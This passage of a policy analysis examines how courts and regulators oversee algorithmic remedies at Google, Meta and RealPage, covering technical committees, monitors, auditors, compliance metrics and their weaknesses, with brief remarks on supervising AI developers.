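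The judgment lasts six years from February 2026, even if Google has not yet started sharing data. Once the plaintiffs finalise the privacy safeguards, Google can take up to six months to build them. Rivals are therefore likely to get less than five years of user data, and any five-year licence signed after February 2027 will outlast the committee unless Mehta extends the judgment. Judge Kollar-Kotelly extended Microsoft's judgment when the company's documents were late. But extra time at the end may be of little use to an AI company, because the industry could change completely by 2032.

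### A blueprint for the committee

In April 2026, while the committee was still taking shape, a group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a Georgetown University institute that connects research with technology policy, published detailed advice for it. In *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google*, Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the committee should work like a small technical organisation instead of an advisory panel. They say it needs engineers with recent hands-on experience, because people who have only managed engineers may struggle to judge whether Google is telling the truth when it says something is technically impossible.

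This advice fits the committee Mehta approved, because its members are two economics professors and three people who have worked as technology executives. They know a lot about markets and products, but they will probably depend on their staff to examine Google's systems. The blueprint also recommends two kinds of privacy specialist. Checking whether a rival stores data securely is fairly routine, but judging whether someone could identify individual users in Google's data requires rarer skills.

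The group wants the committee to have a predictable annual budget so that it does not have to seek approval for each expense. Under the current judgment, the plaintiffs must approve the committee's hires and Google can challenge its bills. A budget would give Google fewer chances to delay the committee's work, although somebody would still have to agree on the total.

Much of the rest is about finding problems before rivals complain. Google's compliance officer would regularly report how long competitors wait for access, how much data they receive and how quickly Google's systems answer them. These would be useful compliance metrics because the committee could compare Google's figures with competitors' own measurements. The committee would also test Google's data-sharing tools before Google put them into use, and would treat any dispute that lasted more than 30 days as a warning sign. Arnao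 and colleagues base these proposals partly on what happened in Europe, where they found that Google had reasons to adopt designs that technically complied with the rules but worked badly for competitors.

Some contributors to the blueprint have a stake in the result. One works for DuckDuckGo, which could use Google's data and search results, and another works for adMarketplace, a search advertising company. A third is from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and filed court briefs supporting the government. The blueprint's main recommendations do not mention the burden on Google of answering a large and active committee, and it calls the Microsoft remedy a success with little discussion of the years of delay. Its advice on engineers and testing still seems sound, because Microsoft's committee found defects in much the same way.

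### The advertising case

Google lost a second antitrust case in April 2025, in Virginia. Website publishers use Google's DFP software to manage the ad space they sell, and Google's AdX exchange auctions that space as each page loads. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two, so that publishers who needed AdX also had to use DFP. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX and eventually give up DFP.

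On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to order a break-up and instead required Google to make its products work with competitors' software and share more information about its auctions. Google's tool for buying advertisements may not favour its own exchange unless this serves the advertiser's goals. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee the changes for six years, not the 15 the plaintiffs sought. However, TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* describes the monitor as internal and appointed by Google. An internal monitor would depend on Google much more than a court-appointed one, which would make the committee's independence especially important.

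Brinkema called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed". She thought the new rules would achieve the same result as a break-up without the long and complicated work of separating Google's systems. She noted that the plaintiffs had not found a buyer, and accepted Google's argument that courts do not normally order break-ups in tying cases. She also thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake the process, although AI had changed advertising technology less than search.

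Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Google estimated that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second, so a botched separation could have hurt many websites that rely on it. The lack of a buyer is a weaker reason, because companies had testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining the business. Possible disruption from AI is a reason to doubt any long-term remedy, including six years of rules written for today's auctions.

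Government lawyers had warned that if Google kept its technology, it could manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Montoya adds that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another way of favouring itself, and had broken rules imposed by competition authorities abroad. Brinkema was not persuaded, reasoning that a break-up is not meant to guarantee that a monopolist will never have a reason to break the law again.

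Montoya and Vaheesan both have ties to the Open Markets Institute, so neither is a neutral observer. But Google's record is relevant, because the judge was deciding how far to trust the same company to follow rules about the same products. The technical committee is the best answer to this criticism. It could, for example, sample auctions and check whether Google's tool sent more bids to AdX than advertisers' goals could explain. Proving why the tool did so would be much harder, since Google could say that its own exchange gave advertisers better results.

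A break-up would remove much of Google's motive to favour AdX, just as AT&T's break-up reduced its motive to favour its own equipment. Nobody would then have to investigate the reasons for each decision. A similar separation could stop an AI developer from favouring its own products in another market. It would not make a dangerous model safer, and a court that wanted safety tests would still have to supervise the developer's conduct.

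The demand for a break-up did push Google to make concessions. Its executives repeatedly offered new promises during the remedies trial, and the company conceded more afterwards, according to the Department of Justice (2026). But Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that federal enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies. Google may therefore take such threats less seriously in future.

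The Justice Department did not rule out appealing Brinkema's decision. By late October, Google was citing its own appeal as a reason to delay a separate trial in New York, where publishers are suing over the same advertising business, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

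## Court-ordered limits on algorithms at Meta and RealPage

Two settlements with the Justice Department put numerical limits on algorithms, whereas the judgments against Google mostly regulate its contracts and dealings with rivals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in 2022 to limit how far the audience for a housing advertisement could differ from the audience the advertiser had chosen. RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, agreed in 2025 to limit the age and source of its data. The settlements miss different kinds of harm because Meta's limits apply to its algorithm's results and RealPage's to its algorithm's inputs.

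### How a housing advertisement loses part of its audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, such as all adults within 15 miles of an apartment building. The budget rarely covers everyone, so Meta's delivery system picks which of these people see the ad. It favours people with a higher predicted chance of responding, and updates its predictions as responses come in. If women click on an ad slightly more often than men in the first few hours, the system may start showing it mainly to women, although the advertiser never asked for that. It can also skew an audience by race without any record of users' race, because the pages people follow and the places they live correlate with race.

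In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertising. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's (formerly Facebook) target advertising system* (2023) explains that the complaint accused Meta of letting advertisers target people by protected traits, offering a tool that found users similar to a group the advertiser had selected, and skewing the audience further with its own delivery algorithms.

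A judge approved a settlement within a week. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary. The sum was trivial for Meta, so the settlement's value lay in the changes it required. Meta stopped using the similarity tool for housing ads, removed targeting options directly related to protected traits, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. The settlement is separate from the privacy order under which outside assessors review how Meta handles personal data.

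While a housing ad runs, the new system repeatedly compares the people who have seen it with the eligible audience. If women are over-represented, it changes how the ad competes in Meta's auction for ad space so that more men see it. Meta has to estimate race, and does so with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and location with census data to give a probability for each racial group. Meta also adds random noise to the totals to protect users' privacy.

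### The permitted gap

The settlement left the exact targets for later because the system did not exist yet. If the department had found the system inadequate, it could have ended the settlement and taken Meta to trial, so Meta had a good reason to agree to reasonable targets. The two sides agreed on them in January 2023.

The agreement calls the gap between the eligible and actual audiences "variance", and the share of ads within the permitted gap "coverage". Meta had to meet the targets in stages. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, these were the targets for December 31, 2023, and they covered the vast majority of Meta's housing ads:

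| Trait | Largest permitted gap | Share of ads that had to be within it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% |

Suppose 55% of a landlord's eligible audience are women, but without correction, women make up only 42% of the people the ad reaches. The gap of 13 percentage points is too large. If the system raises women's share to 48%, the gap falls to 7 points and the ad counts towards the target. If Meta ran 1,000 such ads, at least 917 would have to be within the limit for sex and at least 810 for race. The calculation also works for several racial groups if the gaps are added up and halved, since each extra person from one group means one fewer from another.

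Meta could therefore exceed the limit on some ads and still comply. This is more realistic than the Oakland settlement, which kept a police department under supervision until it met all 51 tasks at the same time. But the target does not restrict how far the remaining ads can exceed the limit. In the example, 83 ads could go almost entirely to men and Meta would still meet the target for sex.

### What Guidehouse checked

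Meta and the department chose Guidehouse, a consultancy, to verify the results. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. In July 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) said Guidehouse had confirmed that the system met the agreed standards.

For its first report, Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every housing ad in the period, separately for sex and estimated race. It also used synthetic data to test how far the results depended on the privacy noise and on the BISG probability threshold Meta used to assign people to groups. In later reports, it tested the effect of measuring only a sample of the eligible audience. Guidehouse then compared its own coverage figures with those Meta reported and found a difference of zero percent.

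The numerical targets made this check possible. If Meta had only promised to deliver housing ads "fairly", Guidehouse would have had to define fairness before measuring anything, and Meta could have disputed that definition. Two people who apply a fixed formula to the same data should get the same result.

That also limits what the perfect match proves. Guidehouse worked from aggregated data that Meta provided, so it mainly confirmed that Meta had done the arithmetic correctly. If Meta had left out some housing ads or miscounted an audience, both sets of figures would have contained the same error. The plaintiffs in Maricopa County caught a similar omission because they had the full data. A reviewer could buy test ads and compare the results with Meta's, or draw its own sample of Meta's raw records, although sampling would expose more personal information.

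Court oversight of Meta was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to NARFocus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023). If it ended on schedule, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system or let anyone check it. Meta may want to keep the system anyway, since it has paid to build it and planned in 2023 to extend it to ads for jobs and credit. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but without regular reports, a new skew in ad delivery would be much harder to detect. Past reports are of limited use because Meta can change its delivery algorithms at any time.

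### What Meta's targets left out

The complaint alleged discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The targets covered only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, so an ad could meet them and still rarely reach families with children.

Checking sex and race separately can also miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose an ad's eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If Meta showed the ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, the variance would be zero for both sex and race, yet no Black woman would see the ad.

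The eligible audience may itself be skewed. A landlord can no longer exclude people by race but can still choose an area where few Black people live, and the system would then reproduce that skew. The correction cannot remove it even when it works properly, but the department can still sue the landlord.

Errors in estimating race are harder to deal with. BISG works poorly for people whose surnames are common in several groups or who live in mixed neighbourhoods. If there were only two groups and the method put 20% of each into the other, every measured gap would shrink to 60% of its true size. A real gap of 15 points would then look like 9 and pass. Actual errors are less even and could distort the figures in other ways. Guidehouse's tests on synthetic data show how sensitive the results are to Meta's settings, but not how often the method is wrong about Meta's users. Comparing the estimates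 with the race that a sample of volunteers report would help, if enough people took part.

The Meta settlement has one of the better compliance metrics for an algorithm. It measures something close to the harm itself, which is that some people don't see housing ads because of who they are. Meta could not meet it just by writing a policy or training its staff.

### Rents based on competitors' data

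RealPage is the largest American provider of commercial software for pricing apartments. The software collected confidential information from landlords, such as the rents in signed leases and how many tenants renewed, and used it to recommend prices to competing landlords. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords were unlawfully sharing information and aligning their prices through RealPage. It also objected to features that favoured rent increases, such as one that let the software recommend rents above a ceiling based on competitors' data but not below the matching floor.

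RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes running the software from training the models behind it. When the software recommends a rent for a particular building, it generally cannot use confidential data from buildings with other owners. One of the narrow exceptions is for a new building whose owner has no comparable building to draw data from. The software can then use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area until the new building has two years of its own data.

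The rules for training are looser. RealPage can use competitors' confidential data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Data from a 15-month lease signed in January 2026 would be a year old in January 2027, but RealPage would normally have to wait until the lease ended that April. To make the rule easier to apply, the judgment treats every lease in a database copy as inactive once the copy is at least 16 months old. RealPage could therefore train on data from a two-year lease that is still in force. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) cites federal figures showing that only about 7% of leases run for more than 12 months, so the exception seems fairly harmless.

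RealPage can train only one model on other owners' rents, and that model predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. Its three existing models cannot identify geographic effects more specific than a state, and any future models trained on such data cannot identify effects more specific than the whole country. The department reasoned that states are usually larger than the local markets in its complaint. This may not hold everywhere, because the judgment's definition of "States" includes the District of Columbia, so a "statewide" effect could apparently be limited to one city.

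The judgment also requires that landlords be able to let recommendations fall as far below the floor as recommendations can rise above the ceiling. It bars RealPage from rewarding landlords for accepting its recommendations.

### RealPage's monitor

The Justice Department chooses the monitor, subject to the court's approval. RealPage can suggest three candidates, but the department can ignore them. The monitor can inspect the software's code, interview employees and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models and sets prices. Checking the dates of training data should be fairly easy if RealPage keeps good records. The listed powers do not expressly include running the software, which Google's technical committee can do. Running it would let the monitor change only a competitor's confidential rents and see whether the recommended price moved.

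RealPage has much less room to obstruct its monitor than Apple had. It can object only to malfeasance, must do so within 20 days, and must pay disputed fees into escrow. It also promised not to cite hardship later as a reason to change the judgment, giving up one of the main arguments the Supreme Court allowed in *Rufo*. To prove civil contempt, the Justice Department has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, a lower standard than courts usually require.

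These terms make the monitor depend heavily on the department, which approves the work plan and settles disputes about it. The monitor reports to the department every year, and the reports stay confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure, so renters will probably not learn what the monitor finds unless the department goes to court. The monitor can talk privately with the judge, but after four years the department can end the judgment by giving notice that it is no longer needed. The department has often changed its position on police decrees and corporate monitors, which makes this a serious weakness.

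The monitor's term is three years from the approval of the work plan, and the judgment lasts seven years. The department can add up to 18 months to the monitor's term, and the extra months need not immediately follow the first three years. It could therefore bring the monitor back near the end of the judgment to check whether RealPage had kept to the rules after the first term. Otherwise, oversight in the later years will depend on RealPage's own audits, sworn statements by its officials and any inspections the department chooses to make.

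Judge William Osteen Jr. approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). That July, a draft judgment for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, still referred to the entry of RealPage's judgment as a future event. This discrepancy has little effect on RealPage's duties, because the company had agreed in November 2025 to follow the terms in the meantime.

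### What RealPage can still do

Before the approval, the department received eight public comments on the settlement. Perlman's (2026) *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* reports that the department told the court the deal fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reported that RealPage's lawyer said the settlement endorsed the legality of changes the company had already made or planned. The restrictions may therefore have burdened RealPage less than their length suggests.

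None of the numerical limits restricts rents themselves. Year-old leases still help show how tenants respond to prices, and the software can use competitors' publicly advertised rents from the same day. Competing landlords who follow its advice could still charge similar rents even if RealPage obeys every rule about data. A cap on rents would have been a poor solution, because wages, construction and many other things affect them. But the monitor could measure how closely the recommendations for competing buildings move together, before and after RealPage retrains its models.

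*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a review of nearly 100 remedies, similarly recommends independent monitors with the power to audit, and experiments that withhold a company's changes from some users to measure the effect. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations behind the review, represents people who are suing chatbot companies, so it has an interest in strong remedies. The advice still fits RealPage well, since comparing similar buildings with and without a model trained on competitors' data would show whether the old data still raised rents.

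The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge suggests that a stricter rule was possible. It bars the company from training its own pricing software on other companies' confidential data, however old, but lets it license software that meets RealPage's looser 12-month rule. That rule could therefore become the standard for other suppliers too, although the parties negotiated it to settle a case against one company.

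Other plaintiffs may get more than the federal settlement provides. Renters who sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords have settled for nearly $360 million, and a court approved the deal in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). RealPage has argued that its federal settlement makes state governments' separate claims moot. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reported that the states asked the court to reject that argument. The federal settlement supports the states' position, since it leaves states that have not settled free to continue their cases and to pass stricter laws on the use of confidential rental data.

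## Meta's privacy assessors and its 2026 auditor for teenage users

The housing settlement is one of several agreements that let outsiders check Meta's work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has required outside assessments of Meta's privacy controls since 2012, when the company was still called Facebook. A court judgment of August 2026 adds an auditor for Meta's treatment of teenage users.

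The first privacy assessor approved Facebook's controls while the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was obtaining data on tens of millions of its users. The new auditor has much broader powers and can reasonably be judged by whether it catches similar failures.

### The assessor that passed Facebook

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling people they could keep information private and then letting others see it. For example, people who limited their posts to friends did not know that apps their friends used could collect the posts too. Facebook settled, and the final order, issued in August 2012, required a comprehensive privacy programme and an independent assessment of it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), although an FTC official had to approve the choice.

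PwC had to certify that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. PwC started with a written statement by Facebook's managers about their own programme. Facebook listed its controls, and PwC checked whether those controls worked as described. Accountants examine financial controls in much the same way, but the method works only if the company has listed the controls that matter.

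In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data through Facebook. About 270,000 people installed his app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the app may have collected data about up to 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015 and accepted written assurances that the data had been deleted. Most users did not find out until March 2018.

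PwC certified Facebook's controls for the two-year period in which Kogan collected the data and again for the two-year period in which Facebook discovered the misuse. The collection would not have looked like a breach, because Kogan's app used access that Facebook had given it. To find the misuse, PwC would have had to follow the data to outside developers, or at least ask how often Facebook did so.

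The New York Times reported in 2018 that PwC had tested Facebook's data-sharing with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones in early 2013, and had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked what the two companies did with the data. PwC still passed the privacy programme as a whole.

Even a very independent assessor would probably have missed Kogan's data collection if it tested only the controls on Facebook's list. Capture may therefore not be the main reason PwC missed it, although PwC had an obvious reason to keep its client happy. An AI developer could pass the same kind of review while a customer misused its model, since the developer's own controls might all work as described.

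### The $5 billion order

In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order. It alleged that Facebook had misled users about how much they could control the data their friends' apps collected about them, had not screened developers before giving them data, and had enforced its rules partly according to how much money a developer brought in. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time, and to accept a stricter order for another 20 years. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, mainly because it did not change the company's business model or hold its executives responsible.

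The new order addressed PwC's method by requiring assessors to gather their own facts and do their own sampling and testing, rather than rely primarily on what managers told them. It barred Facebook from misleading the assessors and allowed the FTC to remove them. They had to report every quarter to a new committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also had to certify the company's compliance, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. Facebook still chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

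Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., took nine months to approve the settlement. In *United States v. Facebook* (2020), he called the company's alleged conduct "stunning" and wrote that the case raised doubts about whether U.S. privacy laws were adequate. He left that question to Congress because judges owe the government considerable deference when they review its settlements.

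In May 2023 the FTC announced that the second assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order. The launch restriction would have given the assessor something close to a veto over new products, a power that none of the monitors at HSBC, Apple or Microsoft had.

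Meta asked Judge Kelly to stop the FTC from changing their settlement. He ruled in November 2023 that he had no power to do so, because his court had approved the penalty, but the privacy rules were in a separate FTC order. Meta then sued the FTC, arguing that the agency's internal proceedings were unconstitutional. Another judge refused to halt those proceedings in March 2024, about three years after the assessor's first findings.

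The 2019 reforms therefore made faults easier to find, but acting on them was still slow. One commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, also questioned whether the FTC could impose the proposed ban on using minors' data, because he was not sure the ban was closely enough connected to the original violations. Even with a good report, a regulator may struggle to justify a much broader remedy on the basis of a weakness in one programme.

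### Eight days of trial

In October 2023 dozens of states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, misled the public about the risks and unlawfully collected data from children under 13. A trial for four of the states began on August 18, 2026. They wanted changes to the platforms and roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026).

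On August 26 the parties asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to enter a consent judgment, and she signed it the same day. They had negotiated for more than two years, with lawyers and technical experts on both sides, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers already knew the case well, having refused in June to dispose of the states' claims before trial. But the same-day approval gave outsiders no real chance to point out weaknesses in the terms.

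Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay up to about $17.2 billion over ten years, of which $12.2 billion is guaranteed, according to an analysis of the documents by PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital advertising. The total includes $459 million to settle separate state complaints about Facebook data that reached third parties, including in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Many headlines gave $18 billion, apparently by adding a separate Texas deal worth more than $1 billion, which JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* describes.

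By default, teenagers will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a supervising parent can loosen these limits. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two hours. Meta must also hide the number of likes, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, offer a feed without personalised recommendations, and improve how it identifies teenagers and younger children. Most of the product changes are due within six months.

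According to JURIST, the courts that enter the judgments can enforce or modify them, but private individuals gain no right to sue over a breach. Because there are 51 state and territorial plaintiffs, one change of government cannot end the supervision. The change in the Justice Department nearly ended supervision of the Minneapolis police. Four days before the Meta deal, the Justice Department asked a court to end a 2019 children's privacy decree against TikTok after the company paid $400 million.

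### Choosing and paying the auditor

The agreement gives most of the work of checking Meta to an independent auditor. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices had to choose the auditor together within 60 days (by about October 26, 2026). If they could not agree, the choice would go to dispute resolution. By early December, there was no public sign that they had chosen anyone.

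Under the 2012 privacy order, Facebook picked its own assessor and needed only the FTC's approval. Meta and the states choose the 2026 auditor jointly, which gives the states an equal say but also lets Meta hold out against a candidate it considers too tough. Judge O'Connor objected to Boeing's veto over its monitor partly for that reason. The threat of dispute resolution should make a veto less useful to Meta, though a long dispute would suit Meta better than the states.

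Meta pays the auditor's reasonable costs. The work plan must include a way for Meta to challenge costs as excessive or duplicative, which is sensible after Apple's long dispute with its monitor over fees. These challenges could also restrain the auditor if Meta can easily use them to delay work it dislikes.

### Access and secrecy

The auditor can examine Meta's systems and records, interview its staff and obtain raw data as well as totals. The raw data is probably the most valuable of these, because the auditor can use it to draw its own sample of teenage accounts and check whether the night block worked. When Guidehouse checked the housing advertisements, it had to rely on Meta's totals.

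The auditor's access covers only material reasonably relevant to the duties in the agreement. Meta can withhold legally privileged material but must describe what it withheld and why. A dispute over access goes first to Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer, then to the states' committee and then to dispute resolution. A company could use each of these steps to slow the auditor down.

The agreement protects employees who talk to the auditor, and the auditor can contact the states freely. PwC's method depended mostly on managers, but an engineer who knows that an age check fails can now tell someone outside the company without first persuading a manager. The California Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), lists the auditor's right to raise concerns with the state's lawyers among the main protections.

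The states must keep the full reports confidential, but the auditor must publish a summary of each one, describing how well Meta carried out its duties, what the auditor recommended and whether Meta adopted the recommendations. These summaries give the public more than it got from HSBC's monitor or Microsoft's technical committee.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, still objects that parents will not see the data they would need to judge for themselves, for example, how often the platform puts their child in contact with dangerous adults. His comments appear in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The objection seems right. Meta could reasonably keep its detection methods secret, since people would use the details to avoid detection, but a yearly count of such contacts would reveal little about them.

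### Who sets the tests

Within 90 days of the auditor's appointment, the auditor, Meta and the states must agree on a work plan that sets the audit's methods, metrics and scope. If they cannot agree, the auditor writes a fair and reasonable plan. This gives the auditor considerable power, because the metrics largely determine what counts as compliance.

The plan is easier to weaken later, because Meta and the auditor can amend it between themselves unless the states object within 20 days. Some amendments will be harmless, such as replacing a test that no longer fits a redesigned app. But a state office that is busy or short of engineers could easily miss the importance of a technical change, which would then take effect without objection. Requiring the states to approve any change to a metric would have been safer.

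The agreement fixes some numbers itself. Within a year Meta must have a system for estimating users' ages, and an accredited testing firm must test each method annually. The main measure is the share of real teenagers whom a method wrongly classes as adults:

| Age-checking method and deadline | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own method, within one year | 7% | 14% |
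| Meta's own method, within two years | 5% | 10% |

Under the agreement, a method that Meta built can treat up to 140 of every 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 as adults in the first year and still meet the target. A commercial product can miss only 100. However, Meta is presumed to comply if it properly uses a certified commercial product, but not if it uses its own method. This presumption gives Meta a reason to rely on a method it did not build, which makes the figures harder for it to manipulate. The tests must also cover differences by race, gender and disability. A method may still do worse on Instagram than in a test, because some teenagers will try hard to pass as adults.

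Meta has more discretion over other metrics. It has to build a new model to detect children under 13 and, after a year, set its own target for how many of their accounts it will remove. The auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable. If Meta misses the target, it has to explain why in writing and describe how it will change the model. The number of removals is a poor measure because it can rise either when detection improves or when more children join.

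When teenagers report harmful content in English or Spanish, Meta must have processes designed to give them a decision within six hours in at least 90% of cases. Like the 180-day limit on Oakland's police investigations, this requirement measures how quickly decisions are made but not whether they are right.

Meta must also interrupt teenagers with pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and give the auditor data on whether the pauses work. But Meta is presumed to comply if it studies the results, considers changes and documents its reasons for making none. It could therefore remain in compliance even if the pauses didn't reduce anyone's use.

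The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* says that the auditor and the states will assess the implementation and "efficacy" of the new features. The data on pauses and age checks should help them assess efficacy, but few of the duties require any particular result. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the company needed "effectiveness obligations" and that someone independent should measure the harm that young people experience. The auditor could, for example, survey teenagers regularly. Without such a survey, the auditor might confirm every year that Meta had built the required features but still not know whether they helped.

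The auditor also cannot review Meta's public claims. The judgment forbids Meta from misleading people about how well its teenage safety features work, but expressly excludes this duty from the audit. Enforcing it requires 30 days' notice and the support of a majority of the states' committee. The exclusion is strange because deception was central to the states' lawsuit, and the auditor will know better than any other outsider whether Meta's claims are true.

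### Eighteen months to a correction

The auditor reports on twelve months at a time. The first reporting period might, for example, begin on March 1, 2027, shortly after most of the product changes are due. If Meta's software stopped applying the night block to some teenagers that day, the formal process could run as follows:

| Step | Latest date in this example |
|---|---|
| The fault begins | March 1, 2027 |
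| The reporting period ends | February 29, 2028 |
| The auditor gives Meta a draft report | March 30, 2028 |
| Meta comments on the draft | April 29, 2028 |
| The auditor issues the final report | May 29, 2028 |
| Meta prepares a plan to correct the fault | June 28, 2028 |
| The auditor approves the plan and Meta starts work | August 27, 2028 |

The fault would have lasted almost 18 months before Meta had to start fixing it, and the fix could take longer. A user who was 16 years and seven months old when the fault began would be an adult before the fix started.

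This is the slowest case in which everyone meets the deadlines. The auditor can warn the states as soon as it finds a serious fault, the states can go to court without waiting for a report, and Meta can fix a fault at any time. A fault that begins near the end of a period would appear in the final report within a few months. Still, a supervisor who must write an annual report tends to organise the work around it, and the agreement sets no short deadline for fixing a fault that the auditor reports early. Google's technical committee, by comparison, reports every three months at first.

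When a final report identifies a material weakness, Meta needs the auditor's approval for its plan to correct it. This is the auditor's main power over Meta, and its other recommendations are not binding. The auditor's influence will therefore depend largely on which weaknesses it calls "material", and Meta has 30 days to argue about that before the final report.

Eighteen months would be very slow for an AI developer, which might replace a faulty model several times in that period. Each report would describe a product customers no longer used. Continuous access to test results, with a duty to report certain faults within days, would suit the developer better than an annual cycle.

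### After the fifth report

Most of Meta's duties last ten years, until August 2036, but the auditor's term ends 120 days after its fifth final report. Fortune (2026) and others correctly described five years of auditing, while some press accounts wrongly gave the auditor ten. In the example above, the fifth report would appear in May 2032 and the auditor would leave that September. Meta would then have almost four years of duties left with no auditor to check them.

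The daily limit and the night block normally last only five years, so the auditor should cover nearly all of that time. But both would expire by late February 2032, about three months before the fifth report in this example. If that report showed that Meta had neglected the limits in their last year, it would be too late to correct the problem.

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by equivalent rules, Meta must cut the daily limit to one hour on each app, with a maximum of two hours in total, and extend the night block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. These stricter limits could last until 2036, so they could apply for several years without an auditor. About $5 billion of Meta's payments also depends on its competitors accepting such rules and on further conditions about what those competitors pay.

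The agreement can also become looser. If a state later gives one of those three companies easier terms on age checks, time limits or accountability, it must adjust Meta's terms to match. A state that accepted a weak auditor at TikTok might therefore have to accept weaker auditing at Meta. The clause understandably protects Meta from stricter treatment than its rivals, but it makes the quality of Meta's supervision depend on negotiations that Meta's auditor takes no part in.

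The states could have covered the later years by having the auditor return for a short inspection in, say, 2034, as the Justice Department can do with RealPage's monitor. The FTC's privacy order handles this better because it provides for assessments every two years for its full 20 years.

### Whether the states got enough

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta presents the deal as a new industry standard and argues that it will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same measures, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument is plausible, and it also suits Meta, which would otherwise lose teenagers' time to its rivals.

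Several privacy groups accept that the terms are an improvement but think they do not address the cause of the problem. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that many of the duties repeat what Meta already claimed to do for teenagers or what some states' laws already require. Meta can still use data about young people's behaviour to keep them on its apps, and teenagers or parents have to choose the feed without personalised recommendations. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes a similar point about Meta's reliance on advertising.

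This criticism matters because the auditor can only check duties in the agreement. It can look at raw data about how the recommendation system treats teenagers, but if the system learns to hold their attention within the two hours, Meta has not necessarily broken any rule. EPIC does see value in making Meta's existing promises enforceable. PwC's experience supports that view, since Facebook had plenty of privacy policies in 2014 but it was hard to find out whether they worked.

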